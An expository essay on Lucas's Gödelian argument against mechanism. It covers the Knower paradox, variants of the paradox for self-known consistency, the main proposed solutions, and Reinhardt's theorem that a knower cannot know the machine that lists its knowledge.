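# The Knower paradox and Lucas's claim that a mind can know its own consistency

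## Lucas's claim to know his own consistency, 1959–1961

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), the British philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that human minds are not machines. He based his argument on the two incompleteness theorems that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931, which limit what any formal system of arithmetic can prove. The argument depends on Lucas's claim that a mind may properly assert its own consistency, while a consistent machine cannot. Around the same time, the logicians David Kaplan and Richard Montague found the Knower paradox, a proof that some very plausible principles about knowing one's own knowledge contradict one another, whether the knower is a person or a machine. Anyone who wants to follow Lucas therefore has to ask how much a mind can know about itself.

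Lucas argues against Mechanism, the thesis that some Turing machine outputs exactly the mathematical sentences that an idealized human mind can prove. A Turing machine is an abstract computer that follows a finite list of instructions. Neither the machine nor the idealized mind ever runs out of memory or time.

### Formal systems, machines and Gödel's theorems

A formal system has a language, axioms, and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones, all specified precisely enough that someone who doesn't understand the subject could check whether a page of formulas is a proof. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, the standard system for the whole numbers with addition and multiplication. A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. In classical logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction, so a system is consistent exactly when there is at least one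 sentence it doesn't prove.

Formal systems correspond to Turing machines that print sentences. Since proofs are checkable, a machine can run through all finite strings of symbols, shortest first, test whether each is a proof, and print the last line of each one that passes. It eventually prints every theorem and nothing else. For the other direction, Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, cites a lemma of the logician William Craig. Given any machine that prints sentences, the nth axiom is the machine's nth sentence written n times, with "and" between the copies. The axioms are checkable because one can count the repetitions in a sentence and run the machine until it has printed that many sentences. The resulting system proves exactly what follows from the machine's output.

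Gödel also needed to express facts about proofs as facts about numbers. He numbered the symbols of the language and coded a string whose symbols have the numbers s₁, s₂, s₃, … as 2^s₁ · 3^s₂ · 5^s₃ · …. A number factors into primes in only one way, so one can always recover the string from its code. ⌜A⌝ denotes the code number of A. With this coding, checking a proof in a system F is a calculation, and there is an arithmetical formula Prov(y) that holds when some number codes a proof in F of the sentence with code y. There is also a sentence Cons(F) of pure arithmetic that holds exactly when F is consistent.

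The diagonal lemma supplies sentences that refer to their own code numbers. For any formula A(x) of arithmetic, there is a sentence G such that arithmetic proves G ↔ A(⌜G⌝). To build G, let d be the function that takes the code n of a formula F(x) and returns the code of F(n), the sentence obtained by replacing x with n. Since d can be computed mechanically, arithmetic can express it. Let B(x) be the formula A(d(x)), let b be its code, and let G be B(b), which is A(d(b)). By the definition of d, d(b) is the code of B(b), which is G. Arithmetic can prove that d(b) = ⌜G⌝, so it proves G ↔ A(⌜G⌝).

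For the first incompleteness theorem, let F be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic and apply the lemma to the formula "x is not provable in F". The result is F's Gödel sentence, with G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝). Suppose F proved G. Some number would code the proof, F could verify this by calculation, and so F would prove Prov(⌜G⌝), which amounts to ¬G. F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, F does not prove G, and since G is equivalent to exactly that, G is true. (To show that F does not prove ¬G either, one needs slightly more than consistency, or a trickier sentence that Barkley Rosser found in 1936. Lucas can do without this half.)

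The second theorem follows from formalizing that proof inside F, which is possible because its steps are elementary. F therefore proves the conditional Cons(F) → G. If F also proved Cons(F), it would prove G, which the first theorem rules out for a consistent system. Hence no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. F also proves the converse conditional, because an inconsistent F would prove G, and G would then be false. Seeing that G is true is therefore equivalent to seeing that F is consistent.

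### The argument and its missing premise

Lucas read his paper to the Oxford Philosophical Society on 30 October 1959. The argument goes in four steps.

1. Every machine is a concrete instance of a formal system. It has a finite number of parts, so it has only so many types of operation and so many initial assumptions. One can write these down as rules and axioms, and a run of the machine then becomes a proof.
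2. Minds can produce truths of arithmetic, so a machine that models a mind must do so too. Its system F includes arithmetic.
3. F has a Gödel sentence G, which F does not prove. The machine cannot produce G as true.
4. Any rational being who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true. So the mind can do something that the machine cannot.

Lucas describes this as a game in which the mechanist moves first. The mechanist may repair his machine by adding G as an axiom, but the repaired machine is a different one with a new Gödel sentence. A machine that adds Gödel sentences automatically still has a Gödel sentence of its own. Alan Turing had remarked in 1950 that nobody can triumph over all machines at once in this way. Lucas accepts this but thinks it irrelevant, because a model of the mind has to be one particular machine, and he claims only to differ from whichever one the mechanist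 names.

To get around the problem, the logician Hartley Rogers suggested letting the machine adopt unproved conjectures, such as Goldbach's, as provisional axioms and drop them if they lead to contradiction. Lucas replies that the machine must choose its conjectures either at random, which makes it a poor imitation of intelligence, or by rule, in which case Gödel's method applies again. This reply is too quick, because a machine that takes sentences back has no list of theorems in the ordinary sense. The philosopher Hilary Putnam, whom Krajewski quotes, later denied that Gödel's theorem applies to such programs.

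The more serious gap is in steps 3 and 4, which both assume that F is consistent. Without that premise, one can conclude only "if F is consistent, then G", which F also proves. Salmon (2001), in *The Limits of Human Mathematics*, credits the objection to Putnam, who published it in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared. The argument mistakenly moves from "I can see that, if F is consistent, G is true" to "if F is consistent, I can see that G is true". Krajewski's example is W. V. Quine's set theory NF, whose consistency he described as an open question in 2020. Understanding Gödel's proof would not be enough to tell whether NF's Gödel sentence was true.

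Lucas saw this gap. He writes that there is no absolute proof that the machine is consistent: "At best we can say that the machine is consistent, provided we are." His argument therefore depends on whether we are entitled to say that we are consistent.

### Lucas's grounds for asserting his own consistency

Rogers thought that a mind could not know its own consistency. Gödel's second theorem seemed to him to prevent anyone from asserting their own consistency, so the case against Mechanism would fail unless human beings had some special attribute that let them do so "while still remaining consistent". Lucas answers that the theorem rules out only a formal proof of a system's consistency within that same system. It follows that a mind that was a machine could not conclude that it was a consistent one, but not that a mind that is not a machine would be limited in the same way. This is correct,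 but it doesn't settle the dispute, which is about whether the mind is a machine. Lucas therefore still needs positive grounds for claiming that a mind can know its own consistency.

Lucas begins by allowing informal arguments from outside the system, and for particular systems he is right to. His example in *The Gödelian Argument* (2003), a talk from 1996, is Gerhard Gentzen's proof that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which uses a form of induction that goes beyond Peano arithmetic. But Gentzen's extra principles are part of what a mind can prove, and Rogers asked about everything a mind can prove. One can step outside Peano arithmetic, but *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes the objection that nobody has shown how to step outside oneself.

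Lucas adds that we must assume our own consistency for thought to be possible. He may be right, but an indispensable assumption can still be false, and step 4 requires us to know that we are consistent.

Lucas also appeals to the fact that we are selective in what we say. This is his main reply to Putnam, who had suggested to him in conversation at Princeton that human beings are inconsistent machines. An inconsistent machine can prove every sentence, including its Gödel sentence, so Lucas's argument doesn't apply to it. Lucas replies that our contradictions are "mistakes rather than set policies". We drop them when we notice them, whereas an inconsistent system would affirm anything, and when a person does that we say he has lost his mind. Lucas then considers a cleverer candidate, an inconsistent machine with a stop-rule that discards the longer proof whenever the machine has proved both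 p and not-p. He rejects it because it would apply a rule of inference on one occasion and not on another, only to avoid a contradiction.

Lucas's argument from selectiveness works only against machines whose contradictions come to light. If a machine's shortest proof of a contradiction is a billion lines long, the machine will look selective about what it asserts for as long as anyone watches it. Lucas partly concedes this, since he recalls that naive set theory seemed to be common sense and turned out to be inconsistent, and he allows that arithmetic as we have formalized it might conceivably prove inconsistent too. People also contradict themselves fairly often without going on to assert everything, as Krajewski notes, so selectiveness is a poor test of consistency.

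Finally, Lucas says that we can in a sense decide to be consistent, by resolving to withdraw one side of any contradiction we find. This seems a fair description of how mathematicians behave. But having a policy for dealing with contradictions does not show whether there are any, and it is hard to see why a machine could not follow the same one.

Near the end of the paper, Lucas says that when we say a conscious being knows something, we imply that he also knows that he knows it, knows that he knows that, and so on. With Kφ for "he knows that φ", this is the principle of positive introspection, Kφ → KKφ. Lucas draws it from the concept of a conscious being and gives no separate argument for it. He adds that a mind is already complete, whereas a machine could take its own performance into account only by acquiring a new part, which would make it a different machine. Even if the principle is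 true, it does not show that a mind can know its own consistency. A person might know, of each thing he knows, that he knows it, and still not know that the whole collection is free of contradiction.

### The mechanist's word

Lucas later shifted the burden of proof to the mechanist. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (2003), a retrospect he first read at a Turing conference in Brighton in April 1990, he rests the machine's consistency "on the word of the mechanist". When a mechanist claims that machine M represents the mind, Lucas asks whether M is consistent. If the mechanist will not vouch for M's consistency, M is not a serious candidate. If he will, Lucas has his premise and infers M's Gödel sentence. Alternatively, Lucas can ask only whether M proves its Gödel sentence. If it does, M is inconsistent. If it does not, M fails to prove something, so it is consistent and the sentence is true.

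The logic is sound. Lucas no longer has to establish his own consistency or check an enormous program, and Putnam's objection no longer applies, because the mechanist has supplied the missing premise.

The need for someone to vouch for a machine's consistency is a problem for Lucas, because no machine can list exactly the consistent machines. If one could, a second machine could write down the Gödel sentence of every machine on the list, together with what follows from these sentences in arithmetic. All of this is true, so the second machine is consistent. It is therefore on the list and proves its own Gödel sentence, which the first incompleteness theorem rules out. Krajewski concludes that a mechanist who could always vouch correctly would already have non-mechanical powers, and that Lucas has assumed what he set out to prove. Lucas answers that someone can know that a particular machine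 is consistent without having a general method. He is right, but Mechanism claims only that a matching machine exists, and Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that there might be one that nobody can vouch for. Salmon observes that showing that nobody can prove Mechanism does not refute it.

The contest has also become uneven, because only Lucas is told that M is consistent. M proves the conditional too, so it would reach its Gödel sentence in one step if someone gave it the same premise. Lucas would call M with this premise added a different machine. But by that standard, he should not count what he infers from testimony among the things his own mind can prove. Salmon denies that such an inference is a proof at all unless someone first proves the premise mathematically. The argument also no longer uses Lucas's 1961 claim that a mind can assert its own consistency, since it now relies on someone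 else's word that a machine is consistent.

Lucas did not withdraw his claim to know his own consistency. In *This Gödel is killing me*, a paper from 1976, Hutton (2003) had argued that a man who knows himself to be consistent must give that belief probability 1, so that no evidence could ever count against it, and that no rational person should hold a belief in that way. Lucas replied in the 1990 talk that knowledge does not require infallibility, and that someone with adequate reasons may say he knows something even though he might conceivably be wrong. This answers Hutton but weakens the case against Mechanism. In a 1951 lecture, which Salmon quotes at length, Gödel allowed that a mind equivalent to a machine might know "with empirical certainty", by induction from many instances, that the machine's results are all true. Only mathematical certainty would be beyond it. Such a mind could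 therefore have well-founded but fallible knowledge of its own consistency.

### Three claims about self-knowledge

"I know that I am consistent" can mean several things, and both sides of the debate slide between them.

- One may know that a given system F is consistent. Here F comes with a specification, such as a list of axioms and rules or the code of a machine, and what one knows is the arithmetical sentence Cons(F).
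- One may know that one's own total knowledge is consistent. This concerns whatever one knows, under that description, and nobody has to have written it out.
- One may know that all one knows is true, that is, that Kφ → φ holds for every φ.

If everything I know is true, then what I know is consistent, because truths do not contradict one another. But consistency does not guarantee truth. Lucas mentions the standard example of a consistent F to which we add the negation of its Gödel sentence. The enlarged system is still consistent but proves something false.

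I can know that my own knowledge is consistent without knowing that F is, even if F happens to list exactly what I know. Similarly, I can know that the winning ticket will win without knowing that ticket 4071 will, even when 4071 is the winning ticket. Salmon makes the corresponding point about mathematics. It is a truism about knowledge that the basis of human mathematical knowledge is consistent, whatever that basis may be. But if some machine lists the axioms, we cannot be mathematically certain that the list is consistent when we identify it by the machine's instructions.

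Lucas's 1961 grounds support, at most, the claim that his total knowledge is consistent, but step 4 needs the claim that F is consistent. To get from one to the other, he would have to know that F lists what he knows, and his only basis for that is the mechanist's assertion. His statement that we are consistent "apart from our mistakes" fits this diagnosis. What remains after removing a person's mistakes is true and therefore consistent, but Lucas does not identify which sentences remain.

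The claim that everything one knows is true looks like the safest of these claims, since it seems to follow from the meaning of "know". Salmon accepts it for that reason, "setting aside worries about the so-called paradox of the knower".

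## The Knower paradox and its version for consistency, 1960–1963 and after

The paradox that Salmon sets aside came out of a classroom puzzle. A teacher announces that there will be an examination next week, and that the class will not know on the morning of the examination that it is coming that day. The students reason that it can't be on Friday, because by Friday morning they would know. That makes Thursday the last possible day, so the same reasoning excludes Thursday, and so on back to Monday. They conclude that there will be no such examination. The teacher gives it on Wednesday, and nobody is expecting it.

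In *A Paradox Regained* (1960), Kaplan and Montague interpreted the announcement as the partly self-referential claim that either the surprise examination will take place or the class knows that this very announcement is false. They then reduced the number of days on which the examination could be held. With no days left, the announcement becomes "you know that this announcement is false". *A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics and the Surprise Test Paradox* (2014) describes the Knower as this case with no days.

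To put this into arithmetic, we add a predicate K to the language and read K(⌜φ⌝) as "the knower knows φ". K applies to code numbers, so the diagonal lemma covers formulas that contain it. It gives a sentence D for which arithmetic proves

D ↔ K(⌜¬D⌝).

De Vos, Verbrugge and Kooi (2023), in *Solutions to the Knower Paradox in the Light of Haack's Criteria*, set out the original derivation line by line. It has three premises:

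- Factivity for ¬D: K(⌜¬D⌝) → ¬D. Call this sentence E.
- The knower knows E.
- Closure: if ¬D follows from E and the knower knows E, then he knows ¬D.

The contradiction takes four steps.

1. Suppose D. By the equivalence, K(⌜¬D⌝), and so ¬D by factivity. D implies its own negation, so ¬D.
2. Step 1 used only arithmetic, logic and E. So ¬D follows from E.
3. The knower knows E, so by closure he knows ¬D. That is, K(⌜¬D⌝).
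4. By the equivalence again, D. This contradicts step 1.

The premises are logically weak, since each concerns a single sentence. Jerzak (2017) points out in *Non-Classical Knowledge* that even closure is used here only in a weak form. The best-known objections to closure concern small risks of error that add up over many premises, but this argument draws its conclusion from one known premise.

### Montague's theorem

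In 1963 Montague found a shorter proof. He kept factivity and replaced the other two premises with necessitation, the rule that the knower knows whatever the theory proves. The proof needs only Robinson's arithmetic, which is roughly Peano arithmetic without induction. Let δ be a sentence with δ ↔ ¬K(⌜δ⌝).

1. By factivity, K(⌜δ⌝) → δ.
2. By the equivalence, δ → ¬K(⌜δ⌝).
3. So K(⌜δ⌝) implies its own negation, and therefore ¬K(⌜δ⌝).
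4. By the equivalence, δ.
5. The theory has now proved δ, so by necessitation K(⌜δ⌝), which contradicts step 3.

Up to step 4, this is Gödel's reasoning about his sentence G, with knowledge in place of provability. Gödel's version does not reach a contradiction because a consistent system F cannot prove Prov(⌜G⌝) → G. If it could, it would prove G.

Necessitation brings in an assumption that is easy to miss, as Alexander and Pedersen (2023) observe in *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic*. Once factivity is an axiom, the rule implies that the knower knows every instance of factivity. Kaplan and Montague had listed this knowledge as a separate premise. The rule seems harmless because a knower who knows the axioms and can follow a proof ought to know the theorem.

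Neither proof depends on the knower being a machine. Gödel's theorems apply to sets of sentences that a machine can list, but in these proofs the known sentences can form any set, and the knower may have learned them through insight, revelation or any other means. So if these principles contradict one another for a machine, they also contradict one another for Lucas.

### The version for consistency

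Lucas claimed less than factivity. He said he could know that he was consistent, and a knower whose knowledge is closed under logic is consistent exactly when ¬K(⌜0=1⌝). That condition follows from a single instance of factivity, K(⌜0=1⌝) → 0=1, because arithmetic refutes 0=1. So one might hope that the weaker claim avoids the paradox.

It is not safe for someone who also accepts positive introspection. Let T be a theory that includes arithmetic and satisfies these conditions:

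- Necessitation: if T proves φ, then T proves K(⌜φ⌝).
- Closure: T proves K(⌜φ → ψ⌝) → (K(⌜φ⌝) → K(⌜ψ⌝)).
- Positive introspection: T proves K(⌜φ⌝) → K(⌜K(⌜φ⌝)⌝).
- Consistency: T proves ¬K(⌜0=1⌝).

Take δ as before, with δ ↔ ¬K(⌜δ⌝).

1. T proves δ → ¬K(⌜δ⌝), so by necessitation the knower knows this conditional.
2. By closure, K(⌜δ⌝) → K(⌜¬K(⌜δ⌝)⌝). If he knows δ, he knows that he does not know it.
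3. By introspection, K(⌜δ⌝) → K(⌜K(⌜δ⌝)⌝). If he knows δ, he also knows that he knows it.
4. Anything follows from a contradiction, so by necessitation and closure, K(⌜δ⌝) → K(⌜0=1⌝).
5. T proves ¬K(⌜0=1⌝), so T proves ¬K(⌜δ⌝).
6. By the equivalence, T proves δ.
7. By necessitation, T proves K(⌜δ⌝), which contradicts step 5.

In *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes*, Gorbow (2023) uses essentially this argument to show that he cannot add full introspection to his theory of knowledge.

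If K means "provable in T", necessitation, closure and introspection are the three conditions from which logicians normally derive Gödel's second theorem, and the seven steps are the usual derivation. But the steps never use the fact that K means provability. Neither does a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955, which states that under those three conditions, if T proves K(⌜φ⌝) → φ, then T proves φ. Since ¬K(⌜0=1⌝) is equivalent to K(⌜0=1⌝) → 0=1, taking φ to be 0=1 shows that a theory that proves the knower consistent also proves 0=1. More generally, T can prove "if the knower knows φ, then φ is true" only for sentences φ that T proves anyway.

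Replacing knowledge with belief does not help much. Richmond Thomason showed in 1980 that similar principles for belief also conflict, and Bolander's *From Logic Programming Semantics to the Consistency of Syntactical Treatments of Knowledge* lists them. Suppose that someone believes the theorems of arithmetic and their consequences, has introspection about his beliefs, and believes of each sentence that if he believes it, it is true, whether or not this is so. He comes to believe δ by the reasoning in Montague's first four steps, and then believes by introspection that he believes δ. But he also believes that δ implies that he does not believe δ. His beliefs are therefore inconsistent, so he believes every sentence.

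If we read K as belief and keep necessitation, closure and introspection, even believing in one's own consistency is enough to make one's beliefs inconsistent. Step 4 is a theorem, so the believer believes it. If he also believes ¬K(⌜0=1⌝), he concludes ¬K(⌜δ⌝) and then δ. Since he now believes δ, by step 4 he believes that 0=1.

### What happens without introspection

The proof needs introspection, since FS, a theory of truth that Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard published in 1987, is consistent and satisfies every other condition on the list. FS has a truth predicate that respects the logical words, so that "not φ" is true exactly when φ is not true, and a rule that allows one to infer "φ is true" once one has proved φ. If we read "true" as "known", the rule becomes necessitation and the clause for "if" gives closure. FS also proves that 0=1 is not true, which becomes ¬K(⌜0=1⌝). Gorbow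 explains that FS is consistent because every finite part of it has a model built on the ordinary numbers, and a proof of a contradiction would use only a finite part.

Taken literally, FS describes a strange knower who, for every sentence, knows either it or its negation. FS is also ω-inconsistent, which means that for some formula A, it proves A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on for every number, and also proves that A fails for some number.

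A smaller theory, S, avoids these oddities. It has only arithmetic, closure, necessitation and ¬K(⌜0=1⌝), and it is consistent because FS contains it. Suppose a knower knows exactly the theorems of S. Closure holds for him because S is closed under logic, he does not know 0=1 because S is consistent, and by definition he knows whatever S proves. So everything S proves about him is true. S proves that he is consistent, so he knows that he is.

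A machine can list the theorems of S, so this knower could be a machine. It knows that whatever it knows is consistent, which is the claim Lucas reserved for minds. Gödel's second theorem does not rule this out. The theorem shows that S cannot prove Cons(S), the arithmetical sentence expressing the consistency of S's axioms and rules, but the knower's claim uses K, a new symbol that nothing in S connects with those axioms and rules.

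Introspection is even true of this machine, since S proves K(⌜φ⌝) whenever it proves φ. But the machine does not know that introspection holds for it in general, and if it did, the seven steps would apply to it. The trouble therefore comes from knowing both that one is consistent and that one has introspection. Lucas would find it hard to give up the second, because he presents introspection as part of the concept of a conscious being, and someone who finds a principle by reflecting on a concept presumably knows it. If he also accepts closure and necessitation as idealizations, his 1961 claims about self-knowledge contradict one another.

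### Schwarz's argument against Lucas

In a 2025 blog post, *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, Schwarz draws a different lesson from Montague's proof. The proof derives δ from arithmetic and a single instance of factivity. Someone who knows these premises and works through the derivation should come to know δ, yet the premises imply that he doesn't know it. Since factivity is part of what "know" means, the easiest way out is to deny that he can come to know δ by going through its proof. But Lucas relies on nearly the same assumption that this denies when he says that anyone who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.

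Lucas could reply that his G is a sentence of pure arithmetic, whereas δ is about the knower's own knowledge, and that perhaps proofs fail to give knowledge only for sentences like δ. That would protect his last inference, from Cons(F) to G, but not his grounds for Cons(F), which include claims about his own knowledge. Schwarz's warning therefore applies one step earlier in the argument than where Schwarz places it.

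Schwarz himself goes further and thinks that our concepts of mathematical knowledge and belief, like our concept of truth, are subtly inconsistent, and that no serious philosophical argument can rest on them.

In April 2026 a commenter on the post objected that the Knower is very close to a Liar sentence, one that says of itself that it is not true. Knowing something requires at least that it be true and that some further condition hold. One can replace the further condition with any claim, such as "the sky is blue", and construct the sentence "It is not the case that this sentence is true and the sky is blue." Montague's reasoning shows that this sentence holds. If it follows that the sentence is true, then the sky is not blue. This argument does not involve knowledge, so the problem may lie with truth. Schwarz largely accepts the point and says it is one reason for his interest in paradoxes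 about belief, which does not entail truth.

His own version for belief concerns the sentences that follow in arithmetic from what a person believes. He argues that a person cannot consistently believe that their own mathematical beliefs are consistent if a machine could list those beliefs or if the person has positive introspection. In the machine's case, positive introspection follows from arithmetic, but only if "believes" is defined in terms of the machine's instructions. The theory S shows that the result can fail when "believes" is a new, undefined predicate.

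The same commenter found another gap, which is that "my mathematical beliefs are consistent" need not be a mathematical belief. Suppose a man's only mathematical belief is that 0=0, and he also believes that his mathematical beliefs are consistent. This doesn't make him believe the complicated formula that expresses their consistency in arithmetic, so no contradiction follows. Schwarz concedes the gap, though he still suspects a real paradox. Lucas could use this to defend his claim to know that he is consistent, but his argument would then fail, because G follows from the arithmetical sentence Cons(F), not from a statement about himself in ordinary English.

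### The ways out

De Vos and colleagues judge solutions by criteria from the philosopher Susan Haack. A solution should give a consistent theory and explain what is wrong with the principle it rejects, besides the fact that it leads to paradox. Almost nobody rejects factivity, so the dispute has mostly been about closure and whether the knower knows that factivity holds.

Stephen Maitzen proposed giving up closure in 1998. Charles Cross replied in 2001 that a paradox remains without it. A sentence is within someone's reach, in the sense needed here, if it follows in arithmetic from something he knows. Anything that follows from a single sentence within his reach is then also within his reach, and whatever is within his reach is true, because only truths follow from truths. If he knows that whatever is within his reach is true, one can rebuild the paradox with "within reach" in place of "known".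 Gabriel Uzquiano answered in 2004 that closure might be the source of the paradox after all, and de Vos and colleagues trace the disagreement to one of the assumptions in Cross's version. Without closure, Lucas could still say that he knows he is consistent. But he gets to G by combining that knowledge with the conditional Cons(F) → G, so he would need a reason to think closure holds for that inference.

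Alexander (2012), in *The Rule of Global Necessitation*, keeps closure and denies that the knower knows that factivity holds. Necessitation makes sense because the knower can follow our proofs, which he can do only if he knows their axioms. Alexander therefore applies the rule only to proofs from arithmetic, closure and introspection, then adds factivity as a truth about the knower that the knower may not know. He proves the resulting theory consistent by the method used above for S, with a knower who knows exactly what follows from arithmetic, closure and introspection. Alexander and Pedersen extend this result to a class of background axioms, so the consistency does not depend on omitting a principle that a critic would insist on. They work in a simpler setting, where they assume the paradoxical sentence outright.

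There are independent reasons to doubt that we know every instance of factivity. Jerzak notes that K(⌜φ⌝) → φ refers to φ only through an arbitrarily assigned code number, so someone who doesn't know which sentence the number stands for may not recognize the instance as a truism. This argument is less convincing for an idealized knower, who can decode any number. Alexander appeals instead to the distinction Gödel drew in 1951 between empirical and mathematical certainty.

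On Alexander's view, Lucas can be consistent and have introspection, and everything he knows can be true. But he can't have mathematical knowledge that he is consistent, because his knowledge would then satisfy all the conditions of the seven-step proof. He might be convinced of his consistency on empirical grounds, but so might a machine. In fact, a machine can list everything that the knower in Alexander's proof knows.

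Jerzak's own solution weakens classical logic. He gives sentences one of three values, 1, ½ or 0, and the negation of a sentence with value ½ also has value ½. δ is such a sentence. In Montague's proof, K(⌜δ⌝) implies its own negation, from which ¬K(⌜δ⌝) follows classically. Jerzak's logic blocks this last step because K(⌜δ⌝) may have the value ½. Using a special conditional that Hartry Field developed for theories of truth, Jerzak keeps factivity, the knower's knowledge of factivity, and a version of closure. Sentences of pure arithmetic always have the value 1 or 0, so ordinary mathematics stays classical.

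Of the three solutions, this one lets Lucas keep the most. He can know that everything he knows is true, and so that he does not know 0=1, and he can reason about Gödel sentences as before. But his case against Mechanism is a proof by contradiction from an assumption about what he knows, so he would have to show that the assumption does not have the value ½. Jerzak also leaves the mathematical case open. In his construction he takes a side on Gödel's disjunction, the claim that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems that it can never solve, so Lucas can't treat the construction as neutral.

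One can also keep classical logic and all the principles but apply them to fewer sentences. Bolander reviews a 1988 result of Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque, who allowed K to apply only to the code of a particular sentence, never to a variable, and required any sentence coded in this way to meet the same restriction. The principles for these sentences are consistent with arithmetic. The sentences include ¬K(⌜0=1⌝) but not δ, so Lucas could know that he is consistent and keep introspection too. He would still have to explain why principles that seem to follow from the meaning of "know" should hold only for these sentences. The restriction has much the same effect as treating knowledge as an operator, like "not". It leaves open whether such a knower could also know which machine lists what he knows.

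## Reinhardt's theorem that a knower cannot know its own code, 1967–2018

Lucas needs more than the knowledge that he is consistent. He also has to recognize the machine that supposedly lists what he knows, and Benacerraf (1967), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, argued that his premises leave open whether he can. Benacerraf rebuilt Lucas's argument as a proof in twenty steps. It starts from the set S of everything a person can prove, together with whatever follows from it by logic. A person can prove only truths, so S is consistent. He has just proved this, so he can prove that S is consistent. Now suppose that there is a machine with code j such that:

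- he can prove that machine j lists the theorems of basic arithmetic,
- he can prove that machine j lists only members of S, and
- machine j does in fact list every member of S.

He can then prove that machine j is consistent, because it lists only members of a consistent set. Since he has its program, he can rewrite this as the arithmetical sentence Cons(W_j), where W_j is the set of code numbers of the sentences that the machine lists. Machine j lists everything in S, so it lists Cons(W_j). By Gödel's second theorem, the machine is inconsistent, and so is S.

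The contradiction shows only that the three assumptions can't all hold, not that no machine lists everything in S, as Lucas would conclude. A person could be machine j and be unable to prove that machine j lists only what he can prove. As Benacerraf puts it, "if I am a Turing machine, then perhaps I cannot ascertain which one". Such a person could still prove that he was consistent under the description "what I can prove", but he could not prove Cons(W_j). If someone handed him a copy of himself in a sealed box, he could watch its output indefinitely without learning how to write its Gödel sentence. If he opened the box and read the program, he still could not prove that the copy lists only what he can prove.

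In an appendix, Benacerraf casts doubt on his own result. The proof assumes that whatever one can prove is true, and that one can prove whatever one has proved. These two principles alone produce a contradiction of the Kaplan–Montague kind, so we learn nothing about machines by deriving a contradiction from the principles and an assumption about machines. Benacerraf hoped that some version of the principles would avoid the contradiction, and left the matter to another paper.

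### Epistemic arithmetic

Epistemic arithmetic is a consistent theory that keeps nearly all of these principles. John Myhill proposed a system of this kind in 1960, and William Reinhardt and Stewart Shapiro developed it in the mid-1980s. It adds to the language of Peano arithmetic a knowledge operator K, which goes in front of a formula in the way "not" does. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, gives these axioms:

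- Kφ, for every logically valid φ
- closure: K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ)
- factivity: Kφ → φ
- positive introspection: Kφ → KKφ
- the axioms of Peano arithmetic, with induction extended to formulas that contain K
- Kφ, whenever φ is one of the axioms above

The last item means that the knower knows the axioms, including factivity. By closure he also knows what follows from them, so necessitation holds too. Montague's theorem shows that factivity and necessitation contradict each other when K is a predicate. They don't here, because K is an operator. The diagonal lemma starts from a formula A(x) and substitutes a number for x. If K is a predicate, A(x) can be ¬K(x), "sentence number x is not known". An operator has to be followed by a formula, so "K 17" is as ungrammatical as "not 17", and the lemma doesn't produce the sentence δ.

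One can show that epistemic arithmetic is consistent by deleting every K from its proofs. Factivity becomes φ → φ, closure and introspection become equally trivial, and the other axioms become truths of logic or axioms of Peano arithmetic. A proof of a contradiction would therefore become a proof of a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. Deleting K amounts to treating "known" as "true". Alexander points out that this can't be done when knowledge is a predicate, since a predicate that held of exactly the true sentences would bring back the Liar.

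Treating knowledge as an operator leaves some meaningful claims without a translation. "Everything I know is true" becomes an endless list of instances of Kφ → φ, one for each φ, and "I know the hundredth sentence on this page" has no counterpart at all. The operator avoids the Knower by making the troublesome sentence impossible to write, which leaves unexplained what was wrong with it.

### The paradox returns through the code

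Reinhardt found that the contradiction comes back if the knower knows his own code. Alexander (2018), in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, gives a short proof. Suppose that for some particular number e, the knower knows every instance of

Kφ ↔ ⌜φ⌝ ∈ W_e.

In other words, he knows that machine e lists exactly what he knows. The right-hand side is ordinary arithmetic, so the diagonal lemma applies to "x ∉ W_e" and gives a sentence G with

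G ↔ ⌜G⌝ ∉ W_e.

1. By the first equivalence, KG ↔ ⌜G⌝ ∈ W_e. Combined with the second, this gives KG ↔ ¬G.
2. By factivity, KG → G.
3. Suppose ¬G. Then KG by step 1, and so G by step 2. Therefore G.
4. The argument so far used arithmetic, the knower's code and one instance of factivity. The knower knows all three, so by closure he knows G. That is, KG.
5. By step 1, ¬G, which contradicts step 3.

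Only step 4 of the proof requires the knower to know that knowledge is factive. Step 3 requires only that KG → G be true, but at step 4 the knower must know this to follow the argument himself.

This is Montague's proof with G in place of δ. Treating knowledge as an operator had removed the predicate "is known" from the language, but knowledge of the code puts an arithmetical predicate in its place. G is also a sentence of pure arithmetic, so the knower can't dismiss it as a peculiar sentence about his own knowledge.

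Weakening known factivity to known consistency doesn't help a knower who also knows that closure and introspection hold for him. Since he knows that G ↔ ¬KG, the seven-step proof from the version for consistency works with G in place of δ. He therefore can't know both his code and ¬K(0=1). Reinhardt also proved a result that is closer to Lucas's original argument and that Koellner calls an absolute version of the second incompleteness theorem. If epistemic arithmetic, or an extension of it, proves that the knower knows of each φ that if he knows φ, then a system F proves φ, it also proves that he knows he does not know Cons(F). He doesn't have to know that F proves only what he knows.

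### Knowing that one is some machine

Koellner, following Reinhardt, distinguishes three claims that a mechanist might make:

- Weak: some machine lists exactly what the mind knows.
- Strong: the mind knows that some machine does this.
- Super-strong: there is a particular machine of which the mind knows this.

Reinhardt's theorem refutes the super-strong claim. Mechanism is only the weak claim, and Reinhardt proved in 1985 that it is consistent with the axioms of knowledge. He conjectured that the strong claim is consistent as well. Since the operator does not allow one to say "everything I know" in a single sentence, he stated it separately for each formula φ(x):

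K(∃e∀x(Kφ(x) ↔ x ∈ W_e)).

For example, let φ(x) be "the xth Turing machine runs forever". The knower then knows that some machine lists exactly the numbers x for which he knows that the xth Turing machine runs forever. Moving K to the right of ∃e would turn this into the claim that he can identify such a machine's code, and a single instance of that claim contradicts epistemic arithmetic.

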